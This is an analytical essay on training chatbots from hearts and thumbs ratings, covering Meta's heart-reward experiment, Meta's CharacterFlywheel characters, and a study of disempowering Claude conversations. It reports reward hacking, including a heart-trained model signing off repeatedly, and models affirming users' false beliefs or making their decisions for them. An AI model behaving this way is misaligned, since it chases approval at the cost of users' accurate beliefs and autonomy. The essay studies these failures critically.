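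That answers the objection that single ratings can't teach a model to compare. It doesn't address cases where users leave no rating, because raters were asked to judge every answer in Anthropic's dataset and did so.

### The live test

The three versions started from Llama 3 70B, a larger model. Their training combined P[Love] with two rewards based on expert annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3). P[Love] had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" one and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. Meta then randomly assigned users to a version and counted the hearts each version received over at least a million prompts.

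| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Messages with a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

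In absolute terms, the aggressive version earned about 280 extra hearts per million messages. Nearly all users' experience of it went unrated, as before.

The aggressive version's 28% gain is solid, but the moderate version's 9.7% gain could be due to chance. Han and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if every prompt were independent, even though they had assigned users to versions and one enthusiastic user can send many hearts. If this clustering raised the variance by about a fifth, the moderate version's gain would no longer be statistically significant. The aggressive version's gain would remain significant even with an eightfold increase in variance.

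The study reports a loss of helpfulness of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness reward model uses the Bradley-Terry loss, so its scores have no natural zero. Differences between scores are meaningful, however. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 implies that an annotator would prefer a typical baseline answer to a typical answer from that version about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable loss. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%, a slight loss.

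Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, the kinds of conversation that had supplied many of the hearts in the training data. Answers became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but they didn't get longer. P[Love] distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual answers, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

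### How far the goodbyes trace to the button

Both versions trained on hearts asked follow-up questions such as "How can I help you further?" about half as often as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye again and again, which the researchers call reward hacking. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished them well and signed off after each message.

The steps by which heart reactions led to more goodbyes are unusually well documented. Users tended to give hearts as they left a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. P[Love] gave farewells high scores, and the models trained on it produced more of them.

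The reason users reward farewells is less certain. They may be using the heart to close a conversation, as Magno and Rudin's friends did, in which case the heart itself would be responsible. But people who say goodbye to a chatbot are probably also more pleased with it than people who just leave, and farewells are usually warm, which attracts hearts anywhere in a conversation. Under either of these explanations, a different button could have produced the same pattern. The end of a conversation is also a convenient time to give an optional reaction that requires no typing, whether a heart or a thumb.

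The training method was partly to blame. Most farewells that received hearts presumably answered a user who was already leaving, when a polite goodbye is the right response. P[Love] was trained on only one answer to each prompt, so it had no direct evidence of what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such data make it hard to tell whether the last answer, the prompt or something earlier in the conversation earned the reaction. A reward model can then learn to score farewells highly even if users gave the hearts because they enjoyed the whole chat. Training on comparisons of two answers to the same greeting might have taught it that a goodbye is the wrong reply to "hello".

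The button's design affects where in a conversation users leave hearts. Because Meta trained on single answers and counted a missing heart as a negative, the reward model can learn that pattern as if it reflected which answers users prefer. To separate the effect of the button from that of users' mood, Meta could show some users a visible heart and require others to long-press for it, with the same chat model, and compare where in the conversation the hearts appear. It hasn't published such a test.

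The goodbyes directly account for little of the rise in hearts. If the extra "bye" messages attracted hearts at twice the average rate, as in the training data, an increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would raise the overall heart rate by about 2%, while the aggressive version's gain was 28%. Warm closings without the word "bye" could account for some of the difference, but much of the gain probably came from the change of tone.

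Ending conversations early could raise the heart rate in another way, because Meta measured hearts per message. A user who gives one heart in a ten-message chat has a rate of 10%. If the chatbot ends the chat after eight messages and still gets one heart, the rate is 12.5%, although the user is no happier. Conversations 22% shorter with the same number of hearts would account for the whole gain. There is no evidence that conversations shortened that much, but the study doesn't report conversation length or hearts per user, which would settle the question.

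### Keeping the weight low

Han and colleagues argue that a moderate weight on P[Love], combined with the other rewards, keeps the problem under control. They saw repeated goodbyes only in the aggressive version. They recommend using P[Love] to screen new models only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety, because using it alone would give too much importance to a positive tone.

Their figures support this only in part. The moderate version had a third of the aggressive version's heart weight and about a third of its gain in hearts, but roughly 60% of its increase in goodbyes. It asked as few follow-up questions as the aggressive version. The researchers list it as free of visible reward hacking, but in one of their examples comparing it with the baseline, its reply to a greeting says "It was nice chatting with you" and wishes the user a wonderful day. The drop in questions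 isn't clearly a fault, since many users may welcome fewer routine offers of further help.

The helpfulness reward may have had less chance to prevent needless goodbyes than the weights suggest, because each reward had its own set of training prompts. On the heart reward's prompts, apparently only P[Love] scored the answers, so the other rewards could influence them only through what the model learned elsewhere. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. This should block a goodbye to someone who has just arrived but still allow one to someone who is leaving, though they haven't tested it.

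Neither arrangement helps if hearts are the wrong thing to train for. The main statistical argument for using them was that people who gave them came back, but people also come back to things that are bad for them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people who were often heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages over hundreds of conversations within months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. These are correlations in an unusual group of users, and a long conversation isn't the same as a return a week later. Still, romantic messages are most likely in companionship and role-play, where Meta's heart reward had some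 of its largest effects and where a user's return is weak evidence that the chatbot is doing them good.

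## Why Meta stopped short of training directly on thumbs

Another group at Meta trained classifiers to predict thumbs and other reactions, found four biases in them, and decided not to use them as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* explains the decision in its account of the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

Meta built fifteen versions of the model behind these characters between January 2024 and April 2025. The main reward came from preference models trained on annotators' choices of the more engaging of two replies. Separate classifiers predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested each new version for seven days on randomly assigned users. It measured breadth, roughly the share of days on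 which people used the characters, and depth, the amount of use among those who used them at all.

The thumbs in this product are emoji reactions to a message, like the ones people send their friends. Michigan Public's *TWTS* (2026), a feature on language, describes the thumbs-up reaction as a generally neutral way to show that you have seen a message. One of the friends in Magno's Messenger study thought a thumbs-up would have seemed distant, but an "OK" hand didn't. So some of the thumbs that Meta's classifier learned to predict may have meant "got it" rather than "good answer".

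### Biases that can reorder replies

*CharacterFlywheel* describes each bias in only a sentence or two and gives no counts. It doesn't discuss the interface as a cause, so any link between the interface and these biases is an inference.

Like uneven clicking, a bias does little harm if it shifts the scores of all possible replies to a message by the same amount, but it can rank a worse reply above a better one if it favours some replies over others.

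Meta's thumbs classifiers were biased towards wordy replies over clarifying questions, because users often gave no thumbs-up to an early question and reacted instead to the final, concrete answer.

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 users ask a character to plan a birthday party, and it first asks how many guests are coming. The question gets 5 thumbs-up and the plan that follows gets 90. Another 10,000 users immediately get a plan based on a guess at the number of guests, and that plan gets 60 thumbs-up. Asking first gets more thumbs-up in total, 95 to 60, but a classifier that scores single messages would rate the immediate plan twelve times as likely to get a thumbs-up as the question.

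The interface could well contribute to this. A clarifying question calls for a typed answer, so reacting to it is an extra step that users aren't prompted to take. When the plan arrives, the user may have nothing left to type, and a thumbs-up is an easy way to say thanks. The user could scroll back and reward the question too, but attaching reactions to single messages discourages that. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) likewise warns that some responses draw feedback more readily than others.

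A side-by-side comparison probably wouldn't help. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that annotators who judge a single turn also prefer a complete but presumptuous answer to a clarifying question. They instead judged each clarifying question by the answers it led to. Training on these judgments raised three open models' F1 scores by 4% to 5%. F1 combines the share of expected answers a model finds with the share of its own answers that are right. The users were simulated and their questions were short and factual, so the result doesn't show that real users would give useful ratings after seeing those later answers. But it suggests that rating the whole exchange is more promising than finding another way to rate one message.

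The ending bias can also reorder replies. Meta found that users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. *CharacterFlywheel* calls these phrases flattery and likens the problem to ChatGPT's sycophancy. The comparison seems weak, because GPT-4o endorsed a user's bad business idea, while wishing someone good night doesn't endorse anything they said. The farewells that Han and colleagues' model learned from heart reactions are a closer match.

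People may use the thumbs-up, like the heart, to end a conversation. In one of Rudin's group chats, a friend proposed a call on Tuesday at nine, and another accepted with only a thumbs-up reaction. Suppose a user writes "that's enough planning for now". One reply wishes them good night, and another points out that nobody has booked the room. A classifier biased toward endings would tend to prefer the first. If every candidate reply said good night, the bias would raise all their scores and do little harm.

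A rating button separate from the message reactions would probably collect fewer of these sign-offs, though users would still find it convenient to rate at the end of a chat. Showing two replies side by side should work better, because both appear at the same point in the conversation.

### Biases that mostly shift scores

The ratio of positive to negative labels varied greatly between types of use, such as romantic role-play and image generation. So, as with hearts, a classifier could predict thumbs fairly well just by recognising the type of conversation. For example, if 1% of image replies and 0.1% of romantic ones got a thumbs-up, the classifier could learn that tenfold difference and still be unable to distinguish a good picture from a bad one.

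Most "negative" labels for thumbs-up were probably cases where the user didn't react, so the ratios may reflect how readily people react as much as how satisfied they are. In a romantic scene, a thumbs-up from outside the story could seem out of place, which would be a matter of cultural legitimacy in Davis's framework. People react quickly to a picture. But the characters may also have been better at pictures than at romantic scenes.

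Possible replies to the same romantic message usually belong to the same type of use, so this bias mostly raises or lowers their scores together. Images are an exception, because Meta's characters could generate them on their own. If images attract more thumbs-up, the classifier could give a higher score to a reply that adds an unneeded one.

Side-by-side comparisons cancel a shift that affects both replies, but they don't make scores comparable between conversations. Meta found this with its preference model, which systematically scored longer conversations lower. When engineers looked for difficult prompts by choosing those with the lowest average scores, they got four times too many romantic and role-play prompts. They switched to prompts whose replies varied most in score, a measure that a shared shift doesn't affect.

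Differences between types of use can do more harm when a company trains a chat model directly on thumbs, without a reward model. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes well but codes badly, so it gets most of its thumbs-up for writing and most of its thumbs-down for coding. The researchers simulated this by taking most good examples from one task and most bad examples from another. When only a quarter of the prompts had both a good and a bad answer, KTO made the model worse at the task that supplied most of the bad examples. Reweighting the bad examples to match the prompts of the good ones prevented this decline.

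The remaining bias comes from earlier turns. Meta found that its classifiers relied too much on signs of the user's mood or satisfaction earlier in the conversation and too little on the quality of the last reply. If the user just wrote "you're the best", almost any reply will get a high score. The interface may be partly responsible, because users who enjoyed a whole conversation can only react to individual messages, and they aren't told to judge each message on its own. The classifiers' design also contributes, since Meta gave them the entire conversation as input.

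All possible next replies share the same history, so this bias also shifts their scores by about the same amount, and comparing them side by side should remove most of it. Meta also kept the earlier turns fixed and trained only the final reply, which gave some protection because the model couldn't raise its score by pleasing the user earlier in the conversation. But if a classifier can predict most thumbs from the user's mood, training does less to teach it the finer differences between replies.

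### The failure of version 12

Meta released version 12 in November 2024. In 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from user traffic, the preference model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's. A typical successful version scored higher in 50% to 65% of comparisons. On internal traffic, version 12 scored higher in only 43.7%. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. The previous version had raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

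Meta diagnosed the problem as overfitting, meaning that reinforcement learning had pushed the chat model towards replies that the preference model scored too highly.

*CharacterFlywheel* cites this failure as a reason not to train directly on predicted thumbs, but the preference model behind the 70.7% was trained on comparisons by paid annotators. The paper doesn't say that predicted thumbs were part of version 12's reward, and it doesn't report a live test of a version trained directly on them. The failure is good evidence that strong optimisation can break a learned reward, even one trained on paid comparisons, but it isn't evidence that thumbs were the cause here.

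The thumbs classifier might not have detected the drop in engagement at the last step either. In a small study, Meta found that predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation agreed closely with the preference model, and that their scores generally rose from version 7 to version 12. The scores may therefore have risen for version 12 even though users engaged with it less.

After version 12, Meta decided to keep the preference model's win rate below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The paper says that versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit, but it reports 68.1% for version 14, which had the largest breadth gain, at 8.8%. A large gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since the gap was 27 points for version 12 and 11 points for version 14. Neither rule has much support, because there was only one clear failure.

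### Thumbs as a way to pick examples

Meta kept two of the classifiers, for thumbs-up and continuation, and used their scores to help rank candidate replies in rejection sampling. It then trained the next version of the model to imitate the selected replies.

Picking the best of $k$ replies limits how far a biased score can move the model in one round. It can make any particular reply at most $k$ times as common, leaving aside the minimum score that Meta also required. If the model says an unnecessary goodbye once in 1,000 replies and $k$ is 4, at most 4 in 1,000 of the selected replies will contain one. Reinforcement learning takes many small steps and has no such fixed limit, although the KL penalty restrains it. The protection weakens over repeated rounds because each version can amplify what the last one learned, but Meta tested each version on users before building further on it.

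The two scores may also offset each other's biases. A goodbye attracts thumbs-up but tends to end the conversation, so its continuation score should be low. A clarifying question attracts few thumbs-up but usually gets an answer. The only reason *CharacterFlywheel* gives for choosing these two classifiers is that they performed the most consistently. The continuation score has its own bias, because a character can keep people talking by withholding what they asked for.

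Meta left out the thumbs-down classifier, so the extra scores measure approval but not complaints. A reply that delights some users and offends others could rank above one that most people quietly like. Meta says its approach prevents over-optimisation, and engagement recovered after version 12. But Meta also changed other things at the same time, including the annotation guidelines, and no published test isolates the effect of predicted thumbs.

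### Checks on length, emoji and formatting

Meta also tried to stop its models from gaining approval through superficial style. Before training the preference model, it filtered the pairs of replies by their differences in length and number of emoji, so that the model couldn't simply learn to favour replies that were longer or had more emoji.

Engineers then tracked a changing list of stylistic features, such as length, formatting, emoji and stock phrases like "I feel like...". They compared how often each feature appeared in chosen and rejected replies, and in the replies that rejection sampling accepted and discarded. They also checked the chat model's own output after each stage of training. These comparisons could reveal that a thumbs classifier favored wordy replies, but they would miss unnecessary goodbyes unless someone had listed them as a feature to track.

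The paper says that heavy emoji use became apparent in version 12 and that Meta corrected it in later versions. But its appendix shows emoji in a larger share of version 10's replies (20.2%) than of version 12's (16.7%). The two accounts may rely on different sets of prompts.

In one experiment, Meta hid all emoji from the preference model while it scored replies. The chat model's average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta concluded that chat models copy and amplify the style of earlier turns, and it began cleaning the training prompts as well. That is plausible, but the preference model could also have rewarded a bubbly tone, which tends to come with emoji. The paper doesn't report a repeat of the run with emoji removed from the prompts, which would help separate the two explanations.

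### A product built for engagement

Meta optimised these characters for engagement, and its annotators chose replies on the same basis. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a test of hard maths problems, while the standard Llama 3 model of the same size scored 68.0%. The lower score was acceptable in a product for entertainment and social connection, but it would be a serious loss in an assistant.

The bias against clarifying questions seems most likely to carry over to assistants, where people often make vague requests and want a finished answer. The ending bias may be weaker there, because rating a ChatGPT answer is less like replying to a friend. Romantic role-play is a small part of what most assistants do, but writing and coding could differ in a similar way.

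The live tests also measured success by how much people used the characters. Version 12 counted as a failure because people used them less. A version that flattered its users would have passed if they had come back more often.

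## What Claude users rated highly

Neither a thumbs-up nor how often people return to a chatbot shows whether it did them any good. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude's users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that might weaken their own judgment. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper.

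### Two datasets and three kinds of risk

To estimate how common such conversations are, the researchers randomly sampled 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. For ratings and trends, they used 563,612 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025, with almost equal numbers from each month except the last. Anthropic keeps rated conversations for much longer than ordinary ones, so the researchers could look back a year only by using rated conversations.

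Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone really values, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation could lead to disempowerment. They say doctors have this potential too, because patients depend on them for prescriptions and for an understanding of their illness, but whether it does harm depends on how doctors use it.

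A small Claude model screened out conversations that clearly posed no such risk, such as routine coding. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each of three forms of potential in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table gives the rates in the December sample.

| Form | Example | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude agrees that a neighbour is spying through the user's television | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
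| Distorted value judgments | A user keeps asking Claude whether they are a good person and accepts its verdicts | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | A user lets Claude decide what to say to an ex-partner and sends its messages unchanged | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some form, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

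A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a LessWrong forum post summarizing the research, suspected that false positives alone could exceed such low rates. The published checks don't rule this out. Opus 4.5 matched a human labeller's grade 74% of the time and came within one grade 96% of the time, but on only 50 conversations, which the researchers had picked to include many severe cases. The important boundary for the analysis of ratings is between mild and moderate, and an error of one grade can cross it.

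### Approval and regret

Across the whole thumbs dataset, 79.8% of ratings were thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues compared this baseline with the rate for conversations that showed moderate or severe potential. They also looked at "actualized" cases, in which something the user wrote suggested that the distortion had happened.

| Conversations | Thumbs-up rate | What the user had to show |
|---|---|---|
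| Moderate or severe potential, all three forms | Above 79.8% | Nothing beyond the potential |
| Actualized distorted beliefs | Above 79.8% | A false belief, with stated conviction, action or regret |
| Actualized distorted value judgments | Well below 79.8% | A value taken from Claude, and regret about it |
| Actualized distorted actions | Well below 79.8% | An action Claude had influenced, and regret about it |

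The researchers present the rates in a chart with 95% confidence intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the data. Their text gives the direction of each difference but not its size. Judging by the number of ratings, a group with 1% of them, about 5,600 conversations, would have a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, and a group with 0.1% would have one of more than 3 points. Both margins would be wider if some users had rated many conversations.

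To be counted in the table's last column, users had to do more than act on Claude's advice. The "distorted action" label applies to people who wrote things like "you made me do stupid things", so it would be surprising if they had rated the conversation highly. Someone who sent Claude's message to their sister and was delighted with the result wouldn't count. The table is therefore weak evidence that people like the advice, act on it and then change their minds. Anthropic comes close to that reading when it writes that users tend to rate these exchanges poorly when they appear to have acted on them.

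Distorted beliefs had a different rule, under which a user could qualify by writing "I'm convinced now", which a satisfied person might write just before clicking thumbs-up. The contrast between beliefs and actions therefore comes at least partly from how they were defined.

The low ratings for value judgments are also weak evidence because the researchers detected no actualized cases of this form among the 1.5 million conversations. They also couldn't find a genuine example to check the classifier against while refining it on thumbs data.

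The regretful cases show that users can sometimes record regret with a thumb rating if they return to the same conversation. Anthropic doesn't combine feedback with the user's other conversations, so if a user gives a thumbs-up and complains in a new chat a week later, nothing connects the complaint to the rating. This protects privacy, but it also means that ratings given in the moment mostly stay unchanged.

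Delaying the rating would help less with false beliefs. Most users in that group continued to believe what Claude had confirmed, including some who had ended relationships or lost money over it. If the rating button appeared a month later, they might give another thumbs-up.

### Other reasons for the high ratings

The finding about potential doesn't depend on regret, so it is the more useful of the two. Several things besides a preference for disempowering answers could explain it.

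The classification rules may also partly explain the high ratings. They treat questioning or disputing Claude's claims as a sign of lower severity, and the severe grade for distorted beliefs describes users who rarely push back. People who argue with Claude are probably less pleased with it. If so, the rules remove some dissatisfied users from the group before anyone compares its ratings with the baseline.

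Timing may also have raised the group's ratings. The monthly thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, while moderate and severe potential became more common. Conversations with such potential therefore came disproportionately from months when users rated everything more highly, but the researchers compared them with a single baseline for the whole period. If these conversations were three times as common from June 2025 onward as before, and users rated them like other conversations from the same month, 81.2% would get a thumbs-up, which is 1.4 points above the baseline. Even if they all dated from June 2025 or later, timing would add only about 3 points, so a larger gap would need another explanation.

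Differences between topics are a less likely cause. Sharma and colleagues considered adjusting for topic but found the same pattern in every domain.

Users also choose whether to rate, and $s_+/s_-$, the ratio of the two rating propensities, may be higher for these conversations than for others. People who feel understood may well click more often out of gratitude. If they are 30% more likely to click than other satisfied users, the thumbs-up rate rises from 79.8% to 83.7%, although no more people are satisfied.

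The interface could add to the effect. According to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024), Anthropic told Claude users who gave feedback, in a dialog box, that it might use the chat for training. The notice helps with what Davis calls perception, because users learn what the click does. It probably also discourages some people from rating private conversations, such as those about their marriage. Those who click anyway may trust Claude more than those who don't, which would raise the ratings, but nobody has published a test of this.

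It is also unclear what a rating refers to, because the user clicks beneath one answer but the researchers graded all the turns leading up to it. If Claude confirms a user's suspicions about a colleague and forty messages later fixes the formatting of the user's CV, a thumbs-up for the CV would count as approval of a conversation with distorted beliefs.

Finally, many users who asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" may have wanted the answer Claude gave them. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. An exhausted person who asks for a decision may be right to want one. In that case, the thumbs-up is an accurate record of what the user wanted, and the company has to decide whether providing it is good for the user.

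How much these ratings would matter in training depends on how they would rank different answers to the same prompt, and no one in this study rated two such answers. People who ask whether their partner is a narcissist might often give a thumbs-up whether Claude agrees with them or suggests talking to the partner. Such conversations would then score above the baseline even though the ratings didn't favour the worse answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how users would have rated an alternative. Their result is a good reason to suspect that thumbs ratings reward disempowering answers, but it doesn't establish that a model trained on them would give more such answers.

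### A rising trend among people who click

Moderate and severe potential became more common in the thumbs data over the year, especially after May 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any model. They think a change in who gives feedback, or in what people choose to rate, could partly explain it.

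Conversations with warning signs were over-represented among rated ones. The researchers' screening model flagged 21.6% of 5,000 rated conversations for closer grading, compared with 7.35% of ordinary conversations from December. The researchers caution against comparing absolute rates between the two datasets, because people who rate are a self-selected group. But the comparison is useful for measuring that self-selection, and it suggests that people are about three times as likely to rate a conversation that the model flags. Length may be part of the reason, since longer conversations give people more answers to rate.

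If this over-representation grew during the year, it could produce a rising trend by itself. Suppose 2% of all conversations have moderate or severe potential, and users are at first as likely to rate these as any others. If users then become three times as likely to rate them as other conversations, their share of rated conversations rises from 2% to 5.8%, even though Claude's behavior has not changed.

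Sharma and colleagues suggest that the mix could have changed because, as models improve, fewer people click thumbs-down over Claude failing at a basic task, so other kinds of feedback make up more of the total. The monthly ratings allow a rough check. In October 2024, 757 of every 1,000 ratings were thumbs-up and 243 were thumbs-down. If the thumbs-up rate had reached November 2025's 83.6% only because complaints fell, there would be about 148 thumbs-down for the same 757 thumbs-up, or 905 ratings in total. The share of any group whose numbers stayed the same would then grow by only about a tenth, for example from 1% to 1.1%.

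That seems too small to explain what the researchers describe as a sharp increase. Satisfied programmers may also have stopped clicking once working code no longer seemed remarkable, and this wouldn't show up in the thumbs-up rate. Software development made up a shrinking share of rated conversations. But potential also rose within the topics where it was most common, such as mental health and personal relationships, so a shift between topics can't fully explain the increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, vulnerable people may have begun to rate more often, or Claude's answers may have changed.

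The researchers also tested whether a topic was more popular in months when its conversations showed more potential, as it might be if users liked such conversations. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. These correlations are weak evidence of what users preferred, because they could also arise if potential was rising in both topics while mental health became more popular and software development less so.

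Repeated random samples of ordinary conversations would avoid the bias that arises because only some users click the buttons. The sample from the week in December 2025 could be the first, but it can't be used to learn what happened earlier.

### The preference-model test

Companies can also learn what people prefer without using thumbs. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model, or reward model, favoured disempowering answers. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but the paper doesn't describe the training data, so it's unclear whether they included thumbs ratings.

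The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations that ended with an opening for a disempowering answer, such as a request to make a decision for the user. They kept the 360 that most reliably drew such answers from a model instructed to validate and direct its users. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 answers to each conversation, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which were disempowering. The preference model picked the highest-scoring answer from groups of increasing size. If the model favoured disempowering answers, they should have become more common among its picks as the groups grew.

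The rate barely changed. For comparison, the researchers simulated one selector that always avoided disempowering answers and another that always chose them, and the preference model behaved like neither. However, an average can hide strong preferences that cancel out, and on some prompts the model clearly preferred the disempowering answer.

In one published example, a user who is behind on a report and hasn't eaten writes "just decide for me". One answer orders the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first but adds that the user knows their own situation best, and asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the first 0.84 and the second −0.14. If these are ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, the gap between them predicts that about 73% of raters would choose the first.

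Those raters would have a point, since the two answers give nearly the same advice and the user had asked not to have to decide. In another example, a father whose daughter is crying in her room asks what to do tonight, and the lower-scoring answer responds with a question about what he would have needed at the age of eight. The direct answer's higher score doesn't seem like a serious failure. Sharma and colleagues concede that their grader sometimes treated identical advice differently because of a phrase such as "you know best", and sometimes gave different verdicts for no apparent reason. Such random errors would also hide a real preference, so the flat result is weak evidence that the preference model was neutral.

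Even so, the test suggests that replacing the thumbs wouldn't be enough, because a preference model trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness still did little to discourage these answers. Sharma and colleagues suggest this may be due to people's short-term preferences, since raters usually judge an answer before its consequences are known, however a company collects their ratings.

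They also note that the preference model did not strongly favor disempowering answers, "as raw user feedback would suggest" it should. The button is not necessarily the cause of this gap. The thumbs came from real users rating different conversations, while the preference model scored alternative answers to the same invented prompts, and any of these differences could explain it.

Anthropic could separate the causes by training one reward model on thumbs ratings and another on side-by-side choices by similar users, then running both on the same 360 prompts. If only the model trained on thumbs ratings favoured disempowering answers, the likely cause would be the button or the people who click it. If both did, a third model trained on choices made a week later could show whether the cause is asking users too soon.

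## Correcting the ratings by statistics

A company could leave the buttons as they are and try to remove the selection bias after collecting the ratings. Survey and recommendation-system researchers have long had methods for this, and two papers from 2026 adapt them to chat models. One corrects a product's average rating and the other a reward model.

### Three products with the same ratings

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 800 of them satisfy the user. If satisfied users rate 1% of their answers and dissatisfied users rate 10%, the company receives 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. The apparent approval rate is 29%, although the true rate is 80%.

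It is tempting to conclude that the company should adjust the figure upwards. But two worse products would have produced exactly the same clicks:

| Satisfied users | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1% | 10% | 8 | 20 |
| 500 | 1.6% | 4% | 8 | 20 |
| 286 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 8 | 20 |

In the last row, everybody is equally likely to rate, so 29% is the right answer. From the counts alone, we know only that at least 8 users were satisfied and at least 20 weren't, so the true number of satisfied users could be anything from 8 to 980.

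Statisticians call a quantity like this non-identifiable, because different values of it predict the same data. With a thousand times as many answers, the company could estimate the share of positive ratings, here 29%, more precisely, but all three rows would still fit the data.

With $q$ as the share of satisfied users and $s_+$ and $s_-$ as the two rating propensities, the company sees two numbers, $q s_+$ and $(1-q)s_-$, and has three unknowns. Knowing how the propensities compare would be enough, because

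$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} \times \frac{s_-}{s_+}$$

In the first row, this is 0.4 × 10 = 4, or four satisfied users for every dissatisfied one. The methods below differ mainly in where they get the last fraction.

### Weighting each rating

Inverse-propensity weighting divides each rating by the probability that the user would give it. In the example, each thumbs-up counts as 1/0.01 = 100 satisfied users and each thumbs-down as 1/0.1 = 10 dissatisfied users, which gives totals of 800 satisfied and 200 dissatisfied users.

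Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, apply this weighting to recommendation systems. They prove that the weighted estimate is unbiased if every rating had a known, nonzero chance of reaching the company. Wrong values for these chances, called propensities, bring the bias back. If dissatisfied users rate 10% of the time but the company assumes 5%, it counts 20 thumbs-down as 400 people and estimates satisfaction at 67%. Weighting also magnifies chance variation, since a single extra thumbs-up adds 100 people. Even with correct propensities, 28 ratings give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 90%.

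The best way to learn the propensities is to get ratings from people who wouldn't have volunteered them. Yahoo's internet radio service did this in 2006 by having listeners rate ten songs picked at random. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) compares these ratings with those the same people had volunteered. High ratings were far less common for the random songs. Some of that gap arose because listeners could steer their station towards music they liked, but about 65% also said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. While 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, 78% said the same of songs they hated and 37% of songs they felt neutral about.

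Schnabel and colleagues used the Yahoo data to test their method. For each number of stars, they worked out the propensity as

$$P(\text{rated} \mid r \text{ stars}) = \frac{\text{share of } r \text{ stars among volunteered ratings} \times \text{overall rating rate}}{\text{share of } r \text{ stars in the random sample}}$$

Only 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, were enough to reweight more than 300,000 volunteered ones. The average squared error of the predicted ratings, on a five-point scale, fell from 1.89 to 0.99.

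They also tried estimating propensities without a random sample, using visible facts such as a shopper's age and whether the shop had promoted an item. In a small experiment with 290 people shopping for coats, the squared error fell from 1.20 to 1.09. This approach assumes that the visible facts account for who rates. It wouldn't help in the chatbot example if the company could see no other difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users.

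### Grouping conversations by topic

A chat company knows some facts about every conversation, rated or not, such as its topic. Post-stratification by topic estimates satisfaction within each topic, then averages those estimates, weighting each by the topic's share of all traffic.

Suppose 90% of 5,000 coding answers and 50% of 5,000 travel answers satisfy users. If 1% of coding users and 9% of travel users rate their answers, the company gets 50 coding ratings and 450 travel ratings, and overall approval appears to be 54%. Weighting the two topics equally gives the correct figure, 70%. This works only because satisfied and dissatisfied users of the same topic were equally likely to rate. If people whose code fails rate more often than people whose code runs, the coding figure is wrong, and reweighting the topics won't fix it.

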